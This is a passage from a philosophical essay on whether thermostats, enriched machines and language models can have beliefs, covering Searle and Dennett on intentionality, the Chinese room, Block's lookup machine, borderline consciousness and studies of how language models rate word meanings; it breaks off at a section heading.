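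The framework is more useful for comparing additions. More thermometers or four-zone heating would trigger no new indicators. A thermostat that kept a record of the house and the people in it might gain an indicator at level 2 for having a model of the world. One that had to repair itself to keep existing, as Jonas required, would gain indicators at level 4, and these would also raise its probability at the first three levels. That is largely why the fly scores so much higher than the language model when the weights are equal.

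## Whether human thoughts have their own meaning and machines only borrowed meaning

A thermostat that felt nothing might still have states about the room. Searle and Dennett agree that any meaning in a plain thermostat comes from the people who make and use it. They disagree about whether human thoughts get their meaning in some other way.

### Intrinsic, derived and as-if

In *Intrinsic intentionality*, his 1980 reply to his commentators, Searle argued that people feel inclined to say that thermostats have beliefs because we use the same words for two kinds of description. If he says that he is hungry, or that Jimmy Carter believes he can win the election, he is describing states that people really have. If he says that the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it's raining, he is saying that German speakers use it to say that it's raining, not that the sentence has a mind. He thought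 McCarthy had confused the two.

Searle later split the second kind in two, giving the three headings in Jafarov (2019): intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality. The German sentence has derived intentionality. It really means something, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* reports that Searle thinks the meaning of language rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain. Saying that water "wants" to run downhill is as-if talk, because water has no wants.

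In Searle's view, the numbers on a thermostat's dial have derived intentionality, because they mean temperatures to us and nothing to the thermostat. When a householder says that the thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold, Searle would call that as-if intentionality.

Searle also denied that making a device more active would give it original intentionality. The philosopher John Haugeland had suggested that rich enough activity among a system's meaningful states distinguishes original intentionality. Searle replied that his car engine was active in many rich ways and had no intentionality, whereas a human infant does very little and has it. He would likewise say that Dennett's additions to the thermostat give us more reasons to talk as if it had beliefs, but don't give it intentionality.

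### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett published his main reply in 1987. His example, which he also used in his article with Haugeland, is an American soft-drink machine with a device that tests coins. When someone puts in a quarter, the device enters a state, Q, and accepts the coin. Sometimes a slug, a worthless disc much like a quarter, also puts it into Q, and we call that a mistake. But physics alone doesn't make the device a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters or slugs. We count the slug as the mistake because the people who designed, own and use the machine want quarters.

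Now suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device can't tell the two coins apart, so it works exactly as before, but its mistakes are different:

| Coin | What the device does | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
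| US quarter | Accepts it | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Accepts it | Mistake | Correct |
| A good slug | Accepts it | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett then asks when the change happens. When somebody inserts the first quarter-balboa, the machine's counter might still show over 1.4 million coins from ten years in America. He says the answer depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it has correctly detected one, whatever the counter shows. If it arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody puts the machine to use.

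### Jones and the horse

Dennett's opponents can accept all this. When he raised the example of coin detectors in vending machines, Fodor told him it was irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett realised that they disagreed about whether people's intentionality is derived too.

Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the disagreement with a man called Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose we take him to a Twin Earth that has schmorses instead of horses, and only trained biologists with special apparatus can tell the two apart. When Jones sees a schmorse, he might wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse.

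People who believe in original intentionality say there is a fact about whether Jones believes one of these, the other or, after such a disturbance, perhaps neither, even if nobody can discover it. Searle, Fodor, Dretske, Burge and Kripke take this side. Dennett says that Jones is a more sophisticated coin detector. Once we know Jones's history, what he does and how his responses are useful to him, there may be nothing further to discover. Dennett's allies include Davidson, Haugeland and Ruth Millikan.

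### The robot that guards a sleeper

To persuade people that they are like the coin detector, Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the year 2401. The only way is to sleep until then in a refrigerated capsule, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. You could put the capsule in a fixed building with plenty of water and sunlight, but someone might want to build a motorway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger.

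The robot has to make its own plans, because you will be asleep. It must learn from its errors and decide whether to cooperate with robots that are guarding other people. It has to keep track of its own internal states and be able to report them. Some of its projects may last a century, and some may be unwise. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you.

Dennett's argument has three steps:

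1. Anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality must say this of the robot too, however much it can do, because you built it to serve your purposes.
2. Natural selection built us in a similar way. In the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase, we are "survival machines" for our genes, which are as helpless as the sleeper. We also pursue aims that do our genes no good.
3. Our intentionality is therefore derived too.

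Dennett and Haugeland apply this conclusion to shopping lists. If you memorize a list instead of writing it down, whatever stores it in your brain has the same status as ink on paper.

Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, said he was surprised that philosophers had dismissed the idea as too radical, since the biology isn't controversial. But the biology explains only where our abilities came from. You inherited your eyesight from your parents, but you do the seeing yourself. A sentence depends on other people in a different way, because it would be meaningless if nobody had ever known the language. Searle can therefore accept that thought came from evolution and still deny that it depends on evolution the way a sentence depends on its readers.

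Dennett could answer that this distinction would support the robot's case as well. The robot got its abilities from you, but it makes its own plans while you are asleep and uses its states without anyone having to interpret them. The story therefore gives us good reason to treat the robot and ourselves alike, but less reason to conclude that neither of us has meaning of our own.

### Whether natural selection has any meaning to lend

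Another objection is that natural selection, unlike the robot's builder, has no mind and so can't have a purpose in mind. Genes only behave as if they want to survive, and it is hard to see how real meaning could come from that.

Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he says it can favour something for one reason and not another. Animals with hearts survived because hearts pump blood, not because they beat with a pleasant rhythm, although they do both. He compares this to claims about what someone believes, whose truth can depend on how we describe what the belief is about. For example, Tom can believe something about Cicero but not about Tully, even though they are the same man.

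The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg pointed out that individual molecules fail this test. A biochemistry textbook describes an enzyme that corrects its own errors, reducing its error rate to about one in 3,000, but the enzyme doesn't recognise them *as* errors. Dennett replies that the enzyme exists because natural selection favoured getting rid of errors.

This test is too easy to pass. If a bridge collapses under the only red lorry on the road, it collapses because the lorry was heavy, not because it was red. The explanation is true under one description of the lorry and false under the other, but the bridge has no thoughts about lorries. Natural selection can favour hearts because they pump blood in the same ordinary causal way, without having anything like a purpose.

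Searle said in 1980 that functions depend on an observer, and Dennett partly agrees. Dennett says that the panda's "thumb", a wrist bone that evolution adapted to do a thumb's job, is no more really a wrist bone than it is really a thumb. In his view, we can often find a good interpretation of what a part of an animal is for, but when two interpretations are equally good, nothing makes one of them correct.

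Dennett and Searle draw opposite conclusions from this. Dennett thinks meaning depends on function, so he concludes that meaning can't be any more definite than function is, while Searle thinks our thoughts have meaning in their own right and concludes that meaning can't depend on function. Each conclusion follows from its premises, so the choice between them depends on whether we are more confident that our thoughts have definite meanings or that meaning depends on function.

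### Where the borrowing stops

A sentence gets its meaning from its writer's thoughts. If those thoughts got their meaning from some further source, we would have to ask how that source got its meaning. This regress would never end if all meaning came from somewhere else, so Searle holds that thoughts have meaning of their own.

Dennett stops the regress of borrowed meaning at natural selection, which he says has original intentionality if anything does, because it doesn't get its intentionality from anything else. He quotes Millikan's remark that the purposing at the root "must be unexpressed purposing". In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett later compared Charles Darwin's idea that a process can produce a perfect machine without knowing how to make one with Alan Turing's insight that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

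This ends the regress, but only by allowing meaning to arise from a process that represents nothing. If that can happen over millions of years, Dennett needs a reason why it couldn't also happen within a single life. Dretske thinks learning can produce meaning, and Searle thinks processes in the brain produce it all the time. Dennett answers that no such process would settle exactly what a state means, so none could supply the definite meaning that Searle and Dretske want.

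### Whether we know what we mean

In these discussions, Searle advises his readers to "always insist on the first person point of view". He says it's a plain fact that he doesn't understand Chinese, not an intuition that Dennett could cancel with a contrary one. He allows that he could be wrong even about this, but to show that he was really a competent speaker of Mandarin, we would at least have to establish that he unconsciously knew what many Chinese expressions meant. Kripke similarly called it bizarre to suppose that we have no direct access to whether we mean plus or quus, as part of a reply he thought Wittgenstein would make to the sceptic.

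Dennett rejects this kind of authority. The state of the coin detector came to mean something else without any change inside the machine, and he thinks the same could in principle happen to our thoughts without our noticing. He also points to the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest but surely has no idea that this removes its rivals for its adoptive parents' attention. A person who plans a murder knows what he is doing and why. Dennett accepts that the difference between them is vast but denies that it is all or nothing. The sleeper's robot would also have opinions about its own states, and he says these would probably be the best evidence we could easily get of what those states meant.

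Jones's case partly supports Dennett. Jones can't tell by introspection whether his thought is about horses only or about anything that looks like a horse. But he can tell that it isn't about his boiler, and this is enough for Searle to say that the thought means something *to Jones*, whereas the position of a contact means nothing to a thermostat. Dennett would ask what the difference is, beyond Jones's ability to report his thought and act on it. If there is nothing more, an enriched thermostat that could answer questions about its own states would have a little of what Jones has. Searle would say that the difference also involves consciousness, so he again needs the connection principle or something like it.

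### Believers in original intentionality who disagree with Searle

Fodor, Dretske and Burge agree with Searle that a person's thoughts have definite meanings that don't depend on an interpreter, but disagree with him about where those meanings come from.

Dretske cited Searle's attack on AI with approval, and in 1985 he wrote that even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential. But he told Dennett that it was logically possible for engineers to build an artefact that acquired original intentionality by learning, though not one that had it from the start. The sleeper's robot might therefore begin with meanings borrowed from its builder and acquire some of its own during its first days or years.

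Fodor objected that Dretske would have to say exactly when learning ends and responses begin to count as mistakes. Dennett added that if trial and error during an animal's life can give its states meaning, trial and error among its ancestors should be able to do the same for states it is born with. Dretske responded by denying that there are any innate beliefs.

Fodor thought the mind works by computation, so he had no objection to thinking machines as such. He hoped to explain mistakes without mentioning purposes or evolution. Suppose you see a cow and take it for a horse. Fodor said that cows can cause you to think "horse" only because horses do, but horses would cause you to think it even if cows never did. On his account, this makes the thought about horses, so you are wrong about the cow.

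A plain thermostat fails Fodor's test for being about the room. A cold room and an ice cube both close its contact only by cooling the strip, so the test gives no reason to count the room's effect as correct and the ice cube's as a mistake. Dennett thinks the test doesn't work for people either, because Fodor still has to show that the word "horse" means "horse" rather than "horse or any other four-legged animal that looks like one."

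Searle thinks that what happens inside the brain determines what a thought is about, while Burge argues that two people could have the same internal history and different thoughts if their surroundings were different. Dennett says we should expect this, since it is also true of the coin detector. He objects only to Burge's assumption that there is always a fact about precisely what a person means.

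### What could settle the dispute

We can find out which coins a device accepts and who sent it to Panama, and we can see what Jones does when a biologist tells him about schmorses. But Searle and Dennett could agree about all of this and still disagree about whether Jones's original thought had one definite meaning.

A theory of content would count against Dennett if it gave each state a single meaning without relying on anyone's judgement of what the state was for, and if psychologists could use it to explain behaviour that they couldn't explain otherwise. Burge argues that psychology already counts against Dennett, because its explanations work and refer to what people believe and see. Dennett replies that psychologists decide what a state represents by assuming that evolution designed it well for some job, and that more than one job may fit.

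For example, many animals, from fish to humans, are very sensitive to patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical line. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in nature, such a pattern nearly always comes from another animal facing the viewer. When a fish detects the pattern and prepares to flee, its state could mean "vertical symmetry", "something is looking at me" or "predator". If biologists can explain the fish's behaviour equally well with any of these meanings, Dennett sees no reason to believe that one of them is the real one. His opponents would have a good answer if they could show that one meaning explained something the others didn't.

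Someone could accept that our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection but reject the claim that this meaning is often indefinite. Dennett defends that claim by appealing to W. V. O. Quine, who argued that nothing makes one translation of a foreign language uniquely correct. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects that Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, and that Dennett makes unnecessary opponents by appealing to it.

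It is less clear what kind of successful theory would count against Searle. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, suggested that a future science of the mind would have no use for words like "believe". Searle replied that even if scientists found a new category that put people and thermostats on a single scale, people would still have beliefs, in our present sense of the word, and thermostats wouldn't. But people once classed whales as fish, and biologists had good reasons to reclassify them. If a new concept explained people, dogs and enriched thermostats better than belief does, Searle would have to explain why the old distinction still mattered. He could say that it separates what is conscious from what isn't, but then he would need a way to tell whether an enriched thermostat is conscious.

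## Whether a difference of degree can become a difference in kind

If a plain thermostat has no thoughts, and none of the parts we add has any either, it may seem to follow that the finished device has none, however big it gets. This is premise 3 of the argument against the enriched thermostat, that adding more of what is not thought does not produce thought.

Premise 3 is false as a general rule, because a whole can have a property that none of its parts has. A glass of water is liquid because its molecules hold together while sliding past one another, which no single molecule can do. The rule does hold for some properties, such as electric charge. If no brick in a wall is charged, the wall isn't either, because its charge is the sum of the bricks' charges. Premise 3 would hold if thought were like charge, but we would need a reason to think it is.

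### What the premise would imply about brains

A parallel argument would rule out human thought:

1. A single neuron has no thoughts.
2. More neurons give a brain only more of what a single neuron has.
3. More of what is not thought is not thought.

Therefore a brain has no thoughts, however many neurons it contains.

Ross could accept this conclusion, since he thinks people reason with something that isn't wholly physical. Anyone who believes brains think has to reject premise 2 or premise 3, and which one depends on what "more of what it has" covers. If the phrase covers new connections between neurons, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 is false because connected neurons can think. If it covers only the neurons, and not what they do together, premise 3 may be true, but premise 2 is false. The argument against the thermostat has the same weakness. It looks convincing if we read premise 2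 broadly, to cover every addition, and premise 3 narrowly, to cover only a pile of parts.

A whole can have an ability that none of its parts has, though this can be hard to believe, especially if we imagine being one of the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing small calculations on numbers received from a neighbour and passing the results on. The next day, they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The story's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. He argued that these neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English. They would be wrong, so the students'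 ignorance doesn't show that the stadium understood nothing.

Searle doesn't defend premise 3 as a general rule. In his 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he compared thirst and visual experience to the liquidity of water and the solidity of a table. The behaviour of molecules makes a table solid, and solidity is a real feature of the table, though not of any one molecule. He wrote that neurons likewise cause mental states, which are real features of the brain at a higher level than the single neuron.

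His case against the thermostat must therefore rest on premise 2. He has to show that programs and sensors, unlike neurons, add nothing from which thought could arise. In the review that began the exchange, he argued that a pocket calculator prints "9" when someone enters 3 × 3 but has no idea that "9" means 9. If we tried to tell it what its symbols meant, we could only give it more symbols, which it would also have to interpret.

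### The Library of Congress

The 1982 quarrel between Searle and Dennett was partly about size. Searle complained that the Chinese room's "bits of paper" had been misquoted as "a few slips of paper", though he had made it clear that the program would fill a very large number of bits. Dennett thought that even "bits of paper" made the system sound too small, and suggested imagining a person joined to the Library of Congress and all its staff. Such a system sounds as if it might have powers its parts lack, and Dennett thought it a fairer picture of a program that could hold any conversation in Chinese.

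Searle had already answered this in a letter that Dennett quoted. "No matter how big the program," he wrote, the man with his bits of paper "is no different from man alone", because paper adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that nobody had said it did, since the systems reply credits the understanding to the whole system, not to the man. He compared understanding to enjoying a pizza. The stomach digests the pizza, but it would be a mistake to look inside a person for the part that enjoys it.

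Searle agreed that a system can have properties that its parts lack, but said the issue was how any system, even one as big as the Library of Congress, could attach meaning to its symbols. Neither the man in his Chinese room nor the whole system, he argued, has anything but symbols and rules.

Dennett's library is a useful correction because we can't judge what an enormous program would do by imagining a man with a notepad. But it doesn't explain how the library would understand anything, and readers may find it more convincing than the notepad only because it is larger. Searle's question is fair, but he would have to answer it for brains too, since neurons also respond to signals without knowing what they mean. He says that brains plainly do attach meanings to symbols, whatever the explanation, but this doesn't show that nothing else can.

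### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, argued that Searle was mistaking what he could imagine for what is possible. They asked readers to suppose that someone had used his style of argument against James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
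3. Forces by themselves are not luminance, and are not enough to produce it.

Therefore electricity and magnetism are not light, and are not enough to produce it.

Maxwell's critic supports the third step by imagining a man in a dark room pumping a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light. The room stays pitch dark, so the critic concludes that moving forces around could never produce light.

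Maxwell was still right. The man sees nothing because he moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If he pumps it once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, whereas a wave of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. If he pumped it a hundred million times faster, he would produce radio waves, but the room would still be dark. The room would begin to glow red only if he pumped several million times faster again. Only the speed would have changed, so his failure to light the room by hand is no evidence against Maxwell's theory.

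The Churchlands conclude that the Chinese room proves nothing about whether handling symbols could amount to understanding. They agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think he isn't entitled to assume that syntax is never enough for semantics. In their view, his argument depends almost entirely on that assumption.

The luminous room helps Dennett by suggesting a way to reject premise 1. The Churchlands have Maxwell insist that the dark room already contains light too feeble for anyone to see, much as Dennett claims that a plain thermostat already has a very small amount of belief. Liquid water helps him as a counterexample to premise 3 instead, since a water molecule isn't slightly liquid.

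Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, replied that the comparison fails because the explanation of light is causal "right down to the ground". Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and scientists could investigate whether these included everything that light does. A program's 0s and 1s are abstract, and their only power is to bring about the next step when a machine runs the program, so no research could discover hidden physical powers in them. If the Churchlands meant the computer's physics instead, the comparison would work, but it wouldn't help strong AI, which says that the computer's material doesn't matter.

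Searle added that symbols can have any number of interpretations. The man in the Chinese room can treat the symbols as moves in a chess game, and someone looking through the window might treat them as stock market predictions. He asked which of these meanings the system was supposed to be giving off.

Searle's choice between abstract symbols and physical material leaves out a possibility Chalmers raised, that what matters is how the parts of a system affect one another. This would make thought depend on causes without tying it to one material. Searle's own example, liquidity, works the same way. Water, mercury and molten iron are made of different atoms, but all are liquid because the atoms or molecules in each can move past one another without flying apart. If thought is like liquidity in this respect, a device made of very different parts from a brain's could have it. This doesn't show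 that thought is like liquidity, but Searle can't rule out the possibility just by pointing out that symbols on paper do nothing.

Fewer interpretations also fit a system once it has sensors and motors, as Dennett's enriched thermostat does. The man can pretend that his cards are about chess, but if one of them starts a boiler whenever the room is cold, that pretence will not explain why people in the room get warmer.

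### A gymnasium full of people

The Churchlands also had doubts about machines that follow rules for handling symbols one step at a time. They put more hope in networks like the brain, in which many simple units work at once. Searle argued that these would do no better. He replaced the man in the room with a gymnasium full of English speakers who understand no Chinese, each doing the job of one unit in a network.

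The Churchlands answered that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. They also calculated that Searle would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths, to simulate a brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with over 1,000 connections, and he would need a person for every neuron and a child to run messages along every connection. If someone did assemble them and copied all the connections in a human brain, the Churchlands thought we should expect the result to think, though very slowly.

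Searle allowed that a big enough gymnasium full of people doing calculations might have mental features because of its size and complexity, but he said these would have nothing to do with computation. One man could do all the crowd's calculations one after another. If he could do them without understanding Chinese, the calculations can't be what makes the crowd understand it.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks that only the calculation matters. It is less effective against the Churchlands, who think that how a system carries out its task, including how fast, matters too. Dennett argued in his 1987 essay *Fast Thinking* that a creature isn't intelligent in any practical sense if it can't work out what is happening around it in time to act. A thermostat that took months to conclude that the house was cold would be useless. But it may still have reached the right conclusion, and Searle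 insists that a system can think even if it does so slowly.

### A machine with every answer stored in advance

In the 1982 exchange, Dennett asked what a machine would lack if it could control everything a human body does. A computer that runs an oil refinery really controls it, rather than simulating control. Dennett thought a device with all of the brain's power to control a body would be an artificial brain. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed, although they work quite differently inside.

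Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), had described a machine that makes this point more precisely. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always responds sensibly. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

1. Someone types a sentence, A.
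2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The person types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the cleverness belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

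The list would be enormous. Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. There would then be 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰ possible two-sentence conversations. Block also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each remark the person might make at each point. In the table below, an exchange is one remark and one reply.

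| Length of conversation | Possible conversations | Replies needed for the last remark in the smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 exchange | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 exchanges | 10⁶⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 3 exchanges | 10⁹⁰ | 10⁴⁵ |
| 50 exchanges (about an hour) | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The figures in the middle column are upper limits, because the programmers would leave out conversations with silly replies. Even so, a full list for three exchanges could have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe to store them (physicists usually estimate about 10⁸⁰). Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence *is* just the ability to respond sensibly. If that claim were true, his machine would be intelligent.

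More sensors wouldn't help. Block points out that a camera with a limited number of dots can produce only a limited number of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle list those too. Similarly, if Dennett's enriched thermostat had ten sensors, each with 100 possible readings, there would be 10²⁰ possible combinations at any moment, and an engineer with unlimited time could write down what to do in each case. The device would then start the boiler when it detected people shivering and order fuel before the supply ran out, but it would only be looking up its readings in a list.

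*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. We might support this by pointing out that the machine only types. If asked to open a window, it would reply but leave the window shut. But a robot with a list of movements would open it, so this point doesn't answer Block's fuller version of his argument.

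Dennett heard Block's argument at a conference in 1978 and suggested changing the definition so that a system is intelligent only if it can respond sensibly without the list's need for resources that multiply with every step. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He also thought the new definition was unclear. If a system only has to delay this growth for long enough, a cleverly shortened list might qualify. If it has to avoid the growth altogether, people might not qualify, since our brains may only delay it.

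Block's first reply matters more for the thermostat. We could use the intentional stance to reliably predict what the thermostat with the list would do, so Dennett must either call it a believer or add a condition about how it works. If he adds one, he agrees with Searle and Bennett that behaviour alone isn't enough, though not about what else is needed. Block doesn't think every program would lack intelligence. He says a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own.

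The size of the list also explains why behaviour is still good evidence of thought. No real device could hold such a list, so a device that converses sensibly for an hour on any subject must be producing its replies in some other way.

Block's machine shows that quantity alone isn't enough for thought. Its list may have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, but they don't affect one another, any more than the light sensors in a camera chip do. Quantity still matters, because some kinds of organisation need many parts. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and presumably nobody could rearrange them so that the worm spoke Chinese. For the same reason, a thermostat with one sensor and one switch couldn't connect its evidence in the ways Bennett requires, however its maker arranged those parts.

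### The first mammal

Even if enough parts in the right arrangement can produce thought, Dennett denies that one particular addition would turn a thermostat into a thinker. He has said that there is "no magic moment". In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he supports this kind of view with a puzzle about mammals. Suppose that every mammal had a mammal for a mother, and that there have been only a finite number of mammals. The first assumption means that the line of mothers would have to go back forever, which contradicts the second, so it seems that there can't have been any mammals at all.

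Dennett argues that mammals came from reptile-like ancestors through so many small changes that there is no point in looking for the first mammal. Every mother in the series closely resembled her daughter, although the animals at the two ends were very different. He thinks that minds arose in the same way, so there need not have been a first thinker.

A fertilised egg has no beliefs and an adult has many, but nobody can name the day the first belief appeared. This is a good reply to anyone who says that thought can't arise gradually because we can't say when it would begin.

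The puzzle doesn't show that a thermostat thinks a little, though. Mammals descend from fish, and a fish isn't even slightly a mammal, although no sharp line marks where mammals began. Similarly, a child who measures 90 centimetres has some height but isn't slightly tall. Dennett needs belief to be like height, so that even the simplest device has some. The mammal example supports only the weaker claim that belief is like tallness, with clear cases at both ends and doubtful ones in between. Someone can accept that claim and still say that a plain thermostat has no beliefs. Dennett disagrees because of his account of what a believer is, not because minds evolved gradually.

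Vagueness is also a problem for his opponents. They might defend premise 3 by saying that adding one part can never turn something that doesn't think into something that does. Repeating this step implies that no number of parts is enough. But the same reasoning would prove that nobody has a full head of hair, since one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. It also works in reverse. If replacing or removing one part can never turn a thinker into a non-thinker, we could start with a person, change one part at a time, and conclude that a thermostat thinks. Since the same reasoning supports both conclusions, it gives us no reason to accept either.

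Small additions don't always have small effects. If we cool pure water one degree at a time at normal pressure, it stays liquid until 0 °C and then begins to freeze, whereas glass softens gradually as it gets hotter. An engineer steadily adding parts to a thermostat might find that nothing important changed until a certain connection was made, or that its abilities grew so smoothly that no addition stood out. We can't tell which would happen just from knowing that the additions are gradual.

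### Borderline beliefs and borderline experiences

Borderline cases of belief are easy to find. In his 2001 article *In-Between Believing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses people who are slowly forgetting something. A man who knew a classmate's surname at college may later recognise it on a list but fail to recall it when asked, and later still may only feel that it began with a G. At some stage there is no clear answer to whether he still believes that this was her name, even if we know everything about what he can and can't do. An enriched thermostat could be a borderline believer in the same way. It might use the fact that it is December when it orders fuel but ignore it when it sets the boiler, and we would not have to say that it definitely did or definitely didn't believe it was December.

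Many philosophers think that experience can't have borderline cases. Someone who is just waking up may have only a dim experience, but it is still an experience. It seems that there is either something it is like to be in a state, however faint, or nothing at all. Integrated information theory is consistent with this view, since it allows experience to come in any amount but draws a sharp line between a very small amount and zero.

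Michael Tye took up this problem in his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021). If consciousness has no borderline cases, it can't have come into existence gradually, but everything else we know about evolution and the brain suggests gradual change. Tye proposes that the most basic particles already have an ingredient of consciousness that has no borderline cases and never had to evolve. The organisation that turns this ingredient into states such as pain did evolve, and it can have borderline cases. On this view, the particles in a thermostat would have the ingredient too, but that wouldn't mean the thermostat felt anything, because it might lack the right organisation.

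Schwitzgebel argues in *Borderline Consciousness* (2023) that we should accept borderline cases of consciousness. He considers a range of animals from the simplest to human beings and sees four options: only humans are conscious, everything is conscious, consciousness appears suddenly at some point in the range, or some animals are borderline cases. He finds the first two hard to believe. The third would require a jump between two very similar animals, and he doubts that their nervous systems differ enough to explain it.

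The usual objection is that we can't imagine a borderline experience. Schwitzgebel replies that this is an unfair test. When we try to imagine a state, we look for a definite experience of being in it, and a borderline state would not have one, so we would fail to imagine such states even if they existed. But this reply doesn't tell us what a borderline experience would be. In the case of the half-forgotten surname, we can describe exactly what the man can still do. Tye could say that we can't do the same for borderline experience because there is nothing to describe.

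If Schwitzgebel is right, engineers could add to a thermostat until it was no longer true that it felt nothing, but not yet true that it felt something. If he is wrong, and a plain thermostat feels nothing while some enriched one feels something, a single change in the series must make the difference. Chalmers finds that odd, but freezing water shows that it is possible. We can see ice form and explain it by how its molecules lock together, though, whereas nobody knows what to look for in the thermostat.

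## Whether language models show that more data and computing power produce thought

Many of the arguments that philosophers once had about thermostats are now about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that has learned only from text is almost the reverse of a thermostat with added sensors. It has enormous computing power but no thermometer, camera or microphone, and it can find out that a room is cold only if somebody types that it is. If such a model has thoughts, then a thinker doesn't need sensors. If it has none, then a great deal of data and computing power isn't enough. (Whether it feels anything is a separate matter, on which the 2026 framework of indicators gave an optimist and a sceptic very different answers.)

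### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then repeatedly combines these lists, using billions of other numbers called parameters, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. After "The room is too", it might give "cold" a probability of 50 percent, "hot" 30 percent and "small" 5 percent. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The program may always pick the most probable token or pick at random according to these probabilities, so that "cold" comes up about half the time. The parameters come from training, in which a computer adjusts them little by little to make the token that actually came next in a huge collection of human writing more probable. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, points out that this procedure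 optimizes for the statistics of language, not for meaning or truth.

The man in Searle's Chinese room could do a language model's calculations by hand, with the parameters as part of his rule book. But no programmer wrote the parameters or knew in advance what they would contain, so researchers have had to investigate what models learn.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

People learn what a flower is partly by seeing, touching and smelling flowers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of this knowledge a model can acquire without a body. They used about 4,442 English words that people had already rated on 18 scales in two surveys, one of 829 people and the other of 3,500. Seven scales measure properties that aren't tied to a particular sense, such as how good or bad, how exciting, or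 how easy to imagine a thing is. Six concern the senses, including touch, smell and sensations inside the body, and five concern movement, such as how much people experience a thing through actions of their hands or legs.

The researchers gave four models instructions that matched the ones people had received, and ran each model four times. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. The researchers judged each model against how well one person's ratings agree with another's. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model fell below this standard.

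| Model | Learned from | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the models met the standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

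Xu and colleagues also compared how people and models group words. Pasta and roses may both get high ratings for smell, but pasta is more like noodles once we also consider how they look and taste. The researchers measured how far apart the words were in each model's ratings and in each person's. The models again resembled people most on the non-sensory scales. OpenAI's models did slightly worse on the sensory scales and much worse on movement, while Google's did much worse on both.

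This gap tells us little about whether the models think. The researchers cite studies in which people born with limited vision represent colours much as sighted people do, and nobody doubts that such people think. The questions also ask about human experience, such as how much "you" experience a flower by smelling. A machine without a nose that answered this literally would give every word the lowest score, so it can match people only by answering as a person would.

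*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains what we could learn by comparing a text-only model with one that has senses. If both represented concepts in the same way, we would have little reason to think that the senses matter here. If they differed, they couldn't be equally good models of the human mind, though a poor model of the human mind might still be a different kind of mind.

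### Adding pictures

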